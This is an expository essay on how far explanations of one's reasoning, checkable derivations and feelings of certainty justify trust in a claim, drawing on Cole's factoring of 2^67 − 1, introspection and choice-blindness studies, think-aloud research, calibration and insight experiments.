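# Explanations of reasoning and checkable derivations as grounds for trusting a claim

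## What is the difference between explaining one's reasoning and giving a derivation?

Someone who makes a technical claim can support it by explaining their reasoning or by giving a derivation. An explanation of reasoning describes how the person reached the conclusion. A derivation is a chain of steps from stated premises to the claim, and a reader can judge each step without knowing who wrote it or how the author found it. In ordinary speech people call both "explaining". Philosophers, mathematicians and psychologists have long studied how much trust each deserves, and the question has become practical now that AI models write out their reasoning and produce proofs.

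### Cole's factors

The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, published this result:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The number on the left is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Numbers of the form 2^n − 1 carry the name of Marin Mersenne, a French friar who in 1644 listed the exponents up to 257 for which he believed them to be prime, that is, to have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Mersenne put 67 on his list. Cole's equation proves him wrong, and a reader with pencil and paper can confirm it without any help from Cole. (Strictly, the multiplication establishes only that the number is not prime. That neither factor splits any further is a separate claim.)

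Most of Cole's article describes his search for the factors of 2^67 − 1. He started from a table of quadratic remainders, which are the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 2^67 − 1. Each known remainder rules out about half of the candidate factors. He used them to sift the first sixteen million natural numbers and found no factor. He then looked for two squares, x² and y², whose difference is 2^67 − 1, because x² − y² factors into (x − y)(x + y). His conditions on x left him with the series 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and more sifting led him to k = 287. This gives x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, and their difference and sum are the two factors.

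Suppose Cole had told his audience all of this except the factors. They would have learned that he was patient and knew his number theory, but his account could have included a mistake in the sifting that nobody noticed. Parts of the account are wrong. *How Cole factored 2^67*, shreevatsa's draft line-by-line commentary on most of the article, gives a counterexample to one of Cole's general statements about his method. The statement implies that if 3 is in the table for a number, both factors of that number leave the same remainder as some square when divided by 3. The number 781 is 28² − 3, so 3 is in its table, but its factors, 11 and 71, both leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and no square does. shreevatsa allows that Cole may have meant something narrower, and a later restatement of the principle holds. Whatever Cole meant, multiplying his factors gives 2^67 − 1.

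The best-known account of Cole's presentation leaves out almost all of his search for the factors. It comes from Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician and popular historian, whose passage the blogger Dr. Thursday (2006) reprints in *Cole's Paper on M67*. According to Bell, Cole walked to the board at the October 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society, worked out 2^67, subtracted 1, multiplied the two factors by longhand, and sat down to vigorous applause without having said a word. Bell added that when he asked Cole in 1911 how long the work had taken, Cole answered "three years of Sundays".

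Readers can check Cole's equation for themselves, but they need testimony to know about his silence, the applause and the Sundays he spent on the factors. In *Hunting Prime Numbers*, the historian Leo Corry finds only one source for these details, Bell, whose stories historians tend to distrust. The Society's Bulletin mentions neither the silence nor an ovation, and there seems to be no other source for the three years of Sundays. Later retellings depart from Bell's account. Some have "twenty years of Sunday afternoons", and ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) turns the applause into a standing ovation. Even Corry dates the meeting to 31 December, while the heading of Cole's article gives 31 October. A derivation can't settle whether the audience clapped. That takes records or testimony, and here the testimony is thin. The factors are the same however many Sundays Cole spent on them,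 and ThatsMaths notes that software now finds them within a split second.

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas caught Mersenne's error about this number before Cole did, though Bell also gives the impression that Cole was first. Cole himself reports that Lucas had announced calculations indicating that both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite (not prime). Lucas probably used a test that can show that a number has factors without finding them, so his readers had to trust that he had calculated correctly. He was right about 67 but wrong about 89, which Corry lists among the exponents that give primes, and readers could not tell from the announcement which result was correct.

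### Three senses of "explanation"

The word "explanation" can mean an account of how someone reached a conclusion or a derivation of it, but it can also mean an account of why the conclusion is true. The three often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can exist without the others.

Cole's multiplication is a derivation showing that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but it doesn't explain why. The smaller number 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, is also composite, and the reason lies in its exponent. Since 15 is 3 × 5, 2^15 equals (2^5)³. Because a³ − 1 is always divisible by a − 1, 32,767 must be divisible by 2^5 − 1, which is 31. The same argument works for every composite exponent. Corry writes that Pietro Cataldi, who died in 1626, was the first to realise that 2^n − 1 can be prime only if n is prime. This argument is a derivation that also explains why the number is composite. But 67 is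 prime, so the argument doesn't apply to 2^67 − 1, and someone who has multiplied out Cole's factors still doesn't know why 2^67 − 1 is composite when 2^61 − 1 is prime.

An explanation of why something is true can also come with no derivation. If a neighbour says that the bridge is closed because the river has flooded, this is useful to a listener who already knows that the bridge is closed. To a listener who doubts it, the flood is at best weak support, and the same explanation would sound just as sensible if the bridge were open. An explanation of this kind assumes that speaker and listener already accept the claim that an argument would try to establish.

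We have only a reconstructed account of how Mersenne chose the numbers on his list, not a derivation. He cannot have tested them all. The historian Stillman Drake worked out the rule that Mersenne apparently followed. As Corry gives it, the exponent must be one more or one less than a power of 2, or three more or three less than a power of 4. The exponent 67 qualifies because it is 64 + 3. The rule is a quite convincing explanation of how 67 got onto the list, but it gives no support to the claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. If anything, a reader who learns of the rule should trust the list less.

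Pierre de Fermat's mistake about a related family of numbers is closer to the borderline. He claimed that 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every n, and in a letter of 1659 he suggested that he had a proof by "infinite descent", his method of ruling out a case by deriving ever smaller ones from it. Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that the claim fails for n = 5, where the number is 4,294,967,297, or 641 × 6,700,417. Naming a method of proof is still only giving an account of one's reasoning. If Fermat had sent the derivation itself, it would have contained a bad step that his correspondents could have looked for.

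### Premises, steps and checkers

A premise is a statement that a derivation takes as given. A step derives a new statement from premises or from statements already derived. A checker is the person or program that judges whether each step follows. For example, a proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. A derivation is valid if every step follows, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

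A valid argument can have a false conclusion, and an invalid argument can consist entirely of true statements. The argument "if p is prime, then 2^p − 1 is prime; 67 is prime; therefore 2^67 − 1 is prime" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Its first premise is also false, since 2^11 − 1 is 2,047, or 23 × 89. In the argument "11 is prime and 2^11 − 1 is composite; 67 is prime; therefore 2^67 − 1 is composite", every statement is true. The argument is still invalid, because replacing 67 with 61 would leave the premises true and make the conclusion false.

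A checker who goes through the steps of a derivation and finds no fault has learned that it is valid. For it to be sound, its premises must also be true. Hardly anyone disputes the premises of elementary arithmetic, but in a field such as medicine or engineering, people may disagree about the premises themselves, and a valid derivation will do little to settle that disagreement. Neither validity nor soundness depends on the author's honesty or skill, so a derivation can in principle convince a reader who does not trust its author.

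In practice the checker has to be able to see the errors, and this depends on how the author writes the derivation down. Sitaker (2021), in *The nature of mathematical discourse*, illustrates this with the claim that 48,303 / 27 = 1,789. The bare claim gives a reader nothing to inspect. Here are two derivations of it:

| By partial products | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| 1,789 × 7 = 12,523 | 1,789 + 1,789 = 3,578 |
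| 1,789 × 20 = 35,780 | 3,578 + 1,789 = 5,367 |
| 12,523 + 35,780 = 48,303 | 53,670 − 5,367 = 48,303 |

Both versions are correct. But if two digits were swapped in the second line on the left, making it 35,870, a reader might take a while to notice. The version on the right needs only additions and a subtraction, which are easier to do in one's head. A similar swap there, 53,760 for 53,670, would also be easier to spot because the number is right next to 5,367 and should have the same digits followed by a zero.

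In the rewritten version, the reader must also see that 27 is 30 − 3, and hence that 27 times 1,789 is 30 times 1,789 minus 3 times 1,789. Sitaker concedes that this takes a little more explaining, and a mistake in the linking argument would do as much damage as a mistake in the sums. He wants a style in which every error is obvious, so that an argument with no obvious errors has no errors. This is an ideal, and he does not measure how often readers catch a slip in either layout. He says he checked these sums mostly with computer programs, which is sensible, but he was then relying on the programs and on having typed the numbers in correctly.

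### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science would place Cole's search in the "context of discovery" and his product in the "context of justification". Reichenbach (1938) used these terms in *Experience and Prediction*. He observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and often skips operations that a complete exposition would need. He therefore thought it hopeless to look for a theory of knowledge that was both logically complete and true to the psychology of thinkers. He thought philosophers should instead study a "rational reconstruction", a logical substitute for the real train of thought that corresponds roughly to the form in which people communicate their thoughts to others. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public.

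Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach did not mean that whatever falls on the justification side is justified. A rational reconstruction may contain logical errors, and Reichenbach treated criticism of it as a further task. Similarly, a text can be laid out as a derivation, with numbered steps and a conclusion at the end, and still be invalid.

The main objection to the distinction is that the two contexts do not separate cleanly. After the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, some scholars rejected the distinction altogether because they thought it too restrictive to judge a scientific argument while ignoring its history. Older ideas of method also support this objection. Francis Bacon told investigators to gather observations in tables, evaluate the tables and refine the results by experiment. According to the Stanford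 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, procedures like his had "probative force", meaning that the way an investigator arrived at a claim also made it secure. Similarly, how investigators in a modern drug trial assigned patients to treatments is part of the history of their result and a large part of the reason to believe it.

Even Cole's article combines a result that readers can check with reports of work it doesn't show. Readers can multiply out the factors it gives for 2^67 − 1. But until those factors turned up, one could only believe Cole's report that sixteen million numbers had yielded no factor, or repeat the sifting. In a footnote, Cole also calls an earlier proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory" and says that he has verified the fact himself by computing a sequence of prime remainders, but he doesn't print the computation. shreevatsa regards the principle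 behind checks of this sort as a good guess rather than a proof, citing Lehmer's *A fallacious principle in the theory of numbers* (1930). The number is prime, and Cole's footnote adds that others had verified it too, but the article offers only these reports and a reference to follow up.

A more modest distinction survives the objection, and Aufrecht traces it to the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene. One can ask two questions about any claim p, "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" The answer to the first may be evidence for the second, as it is in the drug trial, but that has to be shown, and a good answer to the first is not itself an answer to the second. Aufrecht doubts that Reichenbach had this distinction in mind, though she agrees that it is useful. It seems to be enough for deciding what to believe.

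Definitions will not settle how much any of this should persuade a listener, which is a matter of degree. People may describe their own reasoning badly, and even an accurate description may be weak evidence that the conclusion is true. It is also unclear how much confidence is worth as evidence. Before he had the factors, Cole thought it "inevitable" that 2^67 − 1 had exactly two of them, and he was right, but Mersenne seems to have been just as sure of his list, which contained errors. Small steps made the sum with 1,789 easier to check, but they also make a derivation longer, with more places for a slip. It is not obvious how much reliability they add when the claim is long and people disagree about it.

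## What is a person's account of their own reasoning worth to others?

An account of reasoning is testimony about events that nobody else could observe. A listener who relies on it assumes that the speaker is honest and that the speaker was in a position to know. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, disputed the second assumption. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who are asked about these processes work out what would plausibly have caused such a judgement and report that.

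### Reasons after the fact

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a study that they presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained their choice. Choices leaned heavily to the right, and people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to sway people with the smell of the garments. They offered only a guess about its cause, which was that shoppers may be in the habit of waiting to choose until they have seen everything.

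People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

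If people work out their reasons from general knowledge, a stranger with the same knowledge should be able to work them out just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five factors, such as whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants then said how much each factor had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed from one-line descriptions how each factor would affect their own ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

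| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants described the influences on their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. These correlations seem to rest on only five factors each, and the experiment was unpublished when Nisbett and Wilson reported it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The comparison with observers is still useful to a listener, who learns little from a speaker's explanation if they could have guessed it without asking.

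Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would sway people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. Nisbett and Wilson also didn't claim that people are always wrong. Someone knows why he dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. People also do well when their training tells them what should count. Stockbrokers can describe fairly well how they weigh a company's earnings, but Nisbett and Wilson suspected that they were remembering rules they had learned rather than observing their own thinking.

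The stocking study shows that the shoppers as a group were mistaken, but it can't show that any particular shopper was. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could reveal individual mistakes. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a conjuror's trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants spotted the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent, and the figure is no more than 26 per cent even if everyone who later claimed to have noticed is counted. They missed it about as often when the two faces looked quite different as when they looked similar.

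Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features found only in the face they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so some memory of the real choice could survive the switch. Three raters who did not know which reports were which found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons for switched choices and those for real ones. The reports averaged under 40 characters, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Even so, a listener who judged them by how sure or how specific the speaker sounded could not have told an invented reason from a real one.

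This does not show that the reasons people gave for their real choices were false. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a "radical reading" and draw no conclusion about the mechanism. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later experiments found that the effect persists after allowing for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure. But the choices in the original experiment were matters of taste with nothing at stake. People may keep better track of how they reached a technical conclusion after months of work.

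Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, and complain that no experimental programme had carried on its work. Philosophers still dispute what it established. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could report accurately that she had compared the weaves of the stockings and settled on the last pair, without knowing what made that pair look best. That may well answer the sceptics about introspection, but it doesn't help the listener much. Someone deciding whether to trust the shopper's verdict needs to know whether the quality of the stockings caused it.

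### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people give bad reports when asked for information they never attended to. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory, the small store of things they are currently attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only voices those contents or puts an image into words. Someone asked for motives or reasons may have nothing stored to report and so has to infer an answer. The shoppers had presumably paid no attention to position, so they had nothing to remember.

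Under the model, for a report to be reliable, people should speak while they work, because memory of intermediate steps fades quickly, and they should say what they are thinking without explaining it. If they report afterwards, they should recall a particular episode instead of answering a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" Practice makes reporting harder, because a process that has become automatic leaves few intermediate steps to recall.

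Even under these conditions, Ericsson and Simon treated a report as behaviour that a theory has to account for, like an eye movement, and did not ask anyone to take it on trust. If an experimenter asks people whether they broke a problem into subgoals, a "yes" is weak evidence, because someone could easily say it without consulting any memory of the work. If a person immediately names particular subgoals that suit the problem and match his moves, it is much harder to see how he could have done so without remembering. Ericsson and Simon also observe that no researcher would ask people simply to raise a hand when they had solved a problem. The best evidence that someone has a solution is that they can state it, as Cole did when he gave his audience the factors.

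This defence doesn't cover most of the accounts that people offer in support of a claim. For example, an engineer might explain to a committee how she concluded, weeks earlier, that a bridge is safe. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) contrasted thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking, and their theory implies that the engineer's account is the less reliable kind.

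Thinking aloud can change how well people reason. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared those who thought aloud with those who worked in silence. One task was to choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 32 per cent chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21 on average) and a 54 per cent chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32). Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points, lowered it by 14 points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and made no reliable difference to anagrams or pattern puzzles. Each of these figures comes from only six students. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for an effect on the sums, which put a heavy load on memory, but implies that there should have been none on the gambles. Russo and colleagues also had students report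 their thoughts just after finishing. Compared with what people said while thinking aloud, these later reports showed substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four tasks. They concluded that researchers should test whether reports are valid in each case and not rely on a theory to guarantee it.

A later meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, was more favorable to Ericsson and Simon. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03). That average could still hide gains on some tasks and losses on others, and even if thinking aloud doesn't disturb people's thinking, their reports of it may be incomplete or false. The same analysis found that people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. So being asked for an explanation can improve someone's thinking even if the explanation is a poor record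 of it.

### The case for giving accounts anyway

Some writers who post online about careful reasoning give advice that seems to ignore all this. They tell authors to describe what actually led them to a belief instead of hunting for citations to justify it. Their strongest argument is that, to judge how certain a claim is, readers may need to know whether the author suspected it before or after seeing the evidence. Suppose a gardener says that walnut trees harm beans because her beans died in the bed beside her walnut. If she suspected the walnut before planting, the dead beans are a successful prediction. But if she lost the beans first and then looked for a cause, she would have found something near any bed, so the walnut is only a guess worth testing.

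The advice is safer for some parts of an account than for others. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have a great deal of private knowledge about their own past, what they were attending to and what they intended, but deny that people can observe how these things combined to produce a judgement. The gardener may be wrong about why she suspected the walnut, but she can probably remember whether she suspected it in April.

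Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, asks mostly for information of this safer kind. He uses the term "reasoning transparency", and he wants to help readers decide how far to change their minds in response to an analysis. He says authors should open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, indicate which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. That support can range from a careful examination of studies the author is qualified to assess, through shallow skimming, to a vague impression from conversations. He approves of phrases such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which academic journals rarely print. In his own report on consciousness, he warned readers that he had held its four main assumptions before he began, so they shouldn't treat those assumptions as findings.

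Muehlhauser also acknowledges that such reports have limits. When he published probabilities that various animals are conscious, he added that he had "limited introspective access" to why his brain had produced those numbers. Readers can still take the numbers as his opinion, but they cannot inspect how he arrived at them. Writing such reports also takes work. His extreme example, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell of a foundation that distributes mosquito nets, has 125 endnotes, and he thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far.

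The blogger Elizabeth checks claims in non-fiction books before deciding whether to rely on them. She calls a work "epistemically legible" if a reader can easily find the claims that its conclusions depend on and see how to check them. She notes that a legible work can still be wrong. Her example of a legible claim gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700, the method used and the tax records behind it, but she made up the figure. "Historically, England was rich" may be true, but it gives a critic nothing specific to check. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is badly wrong, but credits Dweck with describing her experiments so clearly that critics can say exactly where they disagree.

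A work can also look more legible than it is. Elizabeth remembered James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, as unusually well labelled. When she tried to check its date for the first walled state, she found that neither the introduction nor the first three chapters defined "state". Some advertisements for alternative medicine imitate legibility on purpose, she says, by following exact, well-cited numbers about the brain with a vague promise of wellness. Legible work is also easier to attack, so it attracts more objections than work whose claims are too vague to dispute.

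Being legible in this way makes an account somewhat more like a derivation. Any historian can consult the tax records, no matter who cites them or why. But the author's judgement that the records together support the conclusion usually remains private.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Other writers from the same circles object that much good judgement has no steps to show. Their model is AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go by combining a search through possible continuations with a neural network that scored positions. Anyone can read the continuations, but nobody can say in plain terms how a particular score followed from the enormous number of earlier games it depended on. If people insisted on reasons, a programmer could make AlphaGo display a few continuations that happened to agree with the network's score. These might convince a human player, who would still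 have only a superficial idea of why the program rated the position as it did.

On this view, people often reach a conclusion by one process and produce their reasons by another. Nisbett and Wilson describe something similar, but in their stocking study there was nothing worth knowing beyond the invented reasons. Experts, however, may know something valuable that they can't put into words. If listeners demand explicit reasons, the experts may supply weak ones, and listeners who refute those may reject a judgement that was better than any argument offered for or against it. Experts may also start to choose what they can defend over what they think best. A Go master, for example, would play less well if he made only the moves he could justify to a novice.

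The objectors would test a stated argument by asking whether the speaker would change their mind if someone refuted it. Suppose a builder says an old wall is unsafe and, when asked why, points to a crack above the window. A surveyor shows him that the crack is only in the plaster. If the builder then agrees to work under the wall, the crack was his reason. If he still refuses, his opinion rested on something else, and arguing about the crack wasted their time.

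A person with three independent reasons for a belief can lose one and rightly keep the belief, so it's better to test whether refuting a reason makes them less confident than whether it changes their mind. It's also safer to present the refutation and observe their reaction than to ask them to predict it. In the *Rabbit, Run* study, the students who hadn't read the passage about the crib predicted that it would have increased the story's impact, and they were wrong too. A builder who remains just as confident after the refutation may have a trained eye or may simply be stubborn, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

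The builder can usefully admit that he is judging by feel, and say how many old walls he has worked on and how often such feelings have proved right. A listener can check parts of this account against other people's memories or the builder's records, and giving it removes the temptation to make up a reason. How far a track record like this makes a feeling trustworthy is a question of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

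It would be too strict to let people give only the reasoning that first convinced them. *Explanation vs Rationalization* points out that teachers rightly look for the clearest argument, whichever one they learned first, and that mathematicians who are already sure of a conjecture do nothing wrong by looking for a proof to convince others. Looking for arguments afterwards is more dangerous in fields where it is easier to argue for a false conclusion. There is almost no room to do that in formal proof, some in physics, and a great deal in interior design, where an expert can probably find reasons to put a couch in any corner of the room.

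### What a listener can use

A person's account of their reasoning is most useful to someone who intends to check the claim. A later investigator can learn from Cole's description of his search which numbers he had sifted, and shreevatsa could find the false general statement in that description only because Cole had written it down. A critic who finds a bad step in an account has usually shown that the speaker's argument fails, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

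Listeners also need to know what evidence a speaker used, if only to avoid counting it twice. If two advisers separately say that a company is sound, but both accounts are based on the same auditor's report, the listener has only one piece of evidence, even though the advisers may seem to confirm each other.

An account of how someone searched for evidence matters when they could have chosen which results to show. Suppose a researcher tests twenty useless supplements, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A paper that describes only the successful test looks the same as one by a researcher who ran a single test, and readers who learn about the other nineteen should trust the result much less. Knowing how hard someone searched also helps readers judge an argument.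 *Explanation vs Rationalization* notes that if a determined advocate has looked everywhere for support and the case is still weak, that is some evidence against the claim.

All of this depends on the speaker's word, and a researcher who wants to mislead can leave out the nineteen failures. Scientists therefore register their plans before collecting data, or publish the data and code, so that readers don't have to rely on the researcher's recollection. Admissions such as "I haven't checked" are easier to believe than claims of thoroughness, because an author gains little by inventing them. Fluency and confidence should count for much less, since the people who explained the wrong photograph were as fluent and confident as anyone else.

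## How much evidence is a feeling of certainty?

A speaker's confidence is evidence for a claim only if people feel confident more often about true claims than about false ones. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the share of true claims people are confident about divided by the share of false claims they are confident about. If the ratio is 1, the speaker's confidence tells a listener nothing about whether the claim is true.

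Suppose a listener hears 1,000 technical claims, of which 300 are true. The speakers feel sure of 90 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones. If the claims are put through a check, such as an independent recalculation, 98 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones pass. These numbers are invented for the example.

| | True claims | False claims | Likelihood ratio | Chance that such a claim is true |
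|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 300 | 700 | – | 30% |
| Speaker feels sure | 270 | 420 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Claim passes the check | 294 | 35 | 19.6 | 89% |

The speakers were sure of nearly everything they got right, but they were also sure of most of what they got wrong. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a claim is correct start at 3 to 7, and the speaker's confidence multiplies them by 1.5 to give 4.5 to 7, which is 4.5 out of 11.5, or 39 per cent.

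Doubt is more informative than confidence in this example. The speakers are unsure of 30 true claims and 280 false ones, so a claim that its speaker doubts has only about a 10 per cent chance of being true. Once a claim has passed the check, the speaker's confidence raises the chance that it is true only from 89 to about 93 per cent, even if the check and the speaker make their mistakes independently.

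Calibration is a different measure. It is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims made at that confidence that prove true. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. To be useful, she must also give different numbers for wet and dry days.

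### How often certain people are wrong

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. When people said 100 per cent, they were right only about 70 to 85 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. Their odds were fairly accurate up to about 3 to 1, but when they gave higher odds, they were right hardly more often. At 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, which justifies odds of less than 3 to 1. Even at 10,000 to 1 and above, they were right about 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

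To test whether people had misunderstood large odds, the researchers gave another group a lecture on odds and a chart for converting them into probabilities. That group was overconfident too. To test whether people took the odds seriously, the researchers invited them to bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. In one group, 13 of 19 accepted. They were wrong on 12 per cent of those answers, and all of them would have lost money if the researchers had held them to the bets.

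These percentages also depend on how many questions people would have answered correctly anyway, so they are not likelihood ratios. But they suggest that a listener who hears "a hundred to one" about this sort of question should treat those odds as roughly three to one.

People are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones. Some psychologists think researchers cause part of the overconfidence by choosing questions that mislead people. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, notes that general-knowledge questions seem to produce unusually high overconfidence, and that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or none. All three groups regularly find out whether they were right.

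### Why an answer feels right

The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues ask people for the first answer that comes to mind and a rating of how right it feels, then let them reconsider for as long as they like. In one experiment, 104 people worked on a version of a well-known card puzzle. For example, the rule might be that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, and the four cards might show A, D, 3 and 7. Only the A and the 7 could break this rule, but many people turn over the A and the 3 because they appear in the rule. Thompson's participants judged one card at a time. They chose the cards named in the rule more quickly, felt surer of those choices and spent less time rethinking them. So when a wrong answer comes to mind easily, people can skip the rethinking that might have corrected it.

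The feeling seems to come from how quickly a person thinks of the answer. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) varied how long it took people to give a response they had already thought of, and found no sign that this changed how right it felt. Quick recall is a reasonable guide to a fact someone has met many times, but a poor guide to a problem in which the obvious answer is wrong.

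Even on such problems, the feeling carries some information. In another of Thompson's experiments, 103 people felt less sure of their first answers when a problem's intuitive answer conflicted with its logical one. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* uses questions like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. People who get such questions wrong are overconfident, but people who get them right are more confident still. In three of the article's four studies, the people who answered correctly were even surer of these answers than of their correct answers to versions without a trap, perhaps because they had noticed the tempting answer and rejected it. A listener who hears from only one person can't easily use this difference, since both groups sound sure.

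### Sudden insight

The feeling of sudden insight, or "Aha!", has been more reliable. Danek and Salvi (2020), in *Moment of truth*, argue from recent experiments that a solution accompanied by this feeling is more likely to be correct. In experiments by Salvi, John Kounios and colleagues, people solved puzzles and said whether each answer had come by insight or by working through the possibilities. On the word puzzles, 94 per cent of the insight answers were right, compared with 78 per cent of the others. The odds of being right were nearly 16 to 1 for an insight answer, more than four times the 3.5 to 1 for an analytic one.

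Part of the gap may exist because some of the other answers are guesses. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* summarises Salvi's explanation that insights arrive complete or not at all, while people working step by step can stop early and guess. Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* reports signs of such guessing in the last five seconds before the deadline. If so, the gap would be smaller if people had time to finish.

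Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues (2021), in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, accept that feelings of insight are linked to correct answers but warn against treating accuracy as a property of insight, because the feeling varies between people and experimenters can manipulate it. In Danek and Wiley's *What about False Insights?* (2017), 70 people tried to work out how 37 magic tricks were done. Some had feelings of insight about wrong solutions, though on average these feelings were weaker and people were less certain than when their solutions were correct. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, reliably produced false insights by priming people with related words, then giving them anagrams that looked like words they now half expected. These false insights also felt weaker than true ones.

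In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles with coins or matchsticks that usually tempt people into a wrong first move. The students' Aha! ratings were highest when their first move had been right, although one might expect the feeling to mark solutions reached by getting stuck and then seeing the problem afresh. The feeling may therefore come more from the pleasure and ease of getting an answer than from any deeper understanding of the problem.

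An insight about one thing can also make people more confident about another. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people factual statements, some with a key word scrambled, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People who solved the anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true than statements printed normally, even when it was false. The effect was largest, about 0.63 of a standard deviation, when they reported an Aha! experience. Unscrambling "lithium" is no evidence about the weight of metals, because an experimenter can scramble a word in a false statement as easily as in a true one. The extra confidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

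The team then tested claims that are harder to look up, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022) reports the same effect among 3,000 participants, including a direct replication. A further experiment with 1,564 people found the effect only when the insight and the claim came at the same moment. Any speaker who lets an audience solve a small riddle on the way to a conclusion may be benefiting from this effect, knowingly or not.

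How an insight holds up over time may depend on the field. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again. The average rating of the writers' Aha! ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while that of the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. This fits the view that insight is more trustworthy where problems have definite answers. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants rated the creativity of their own ideas and nobody tested whether the physics was correct. Ratings of the physicists' other ideas rose by about as much, so an Aha! may not have predicted which ideas would last.

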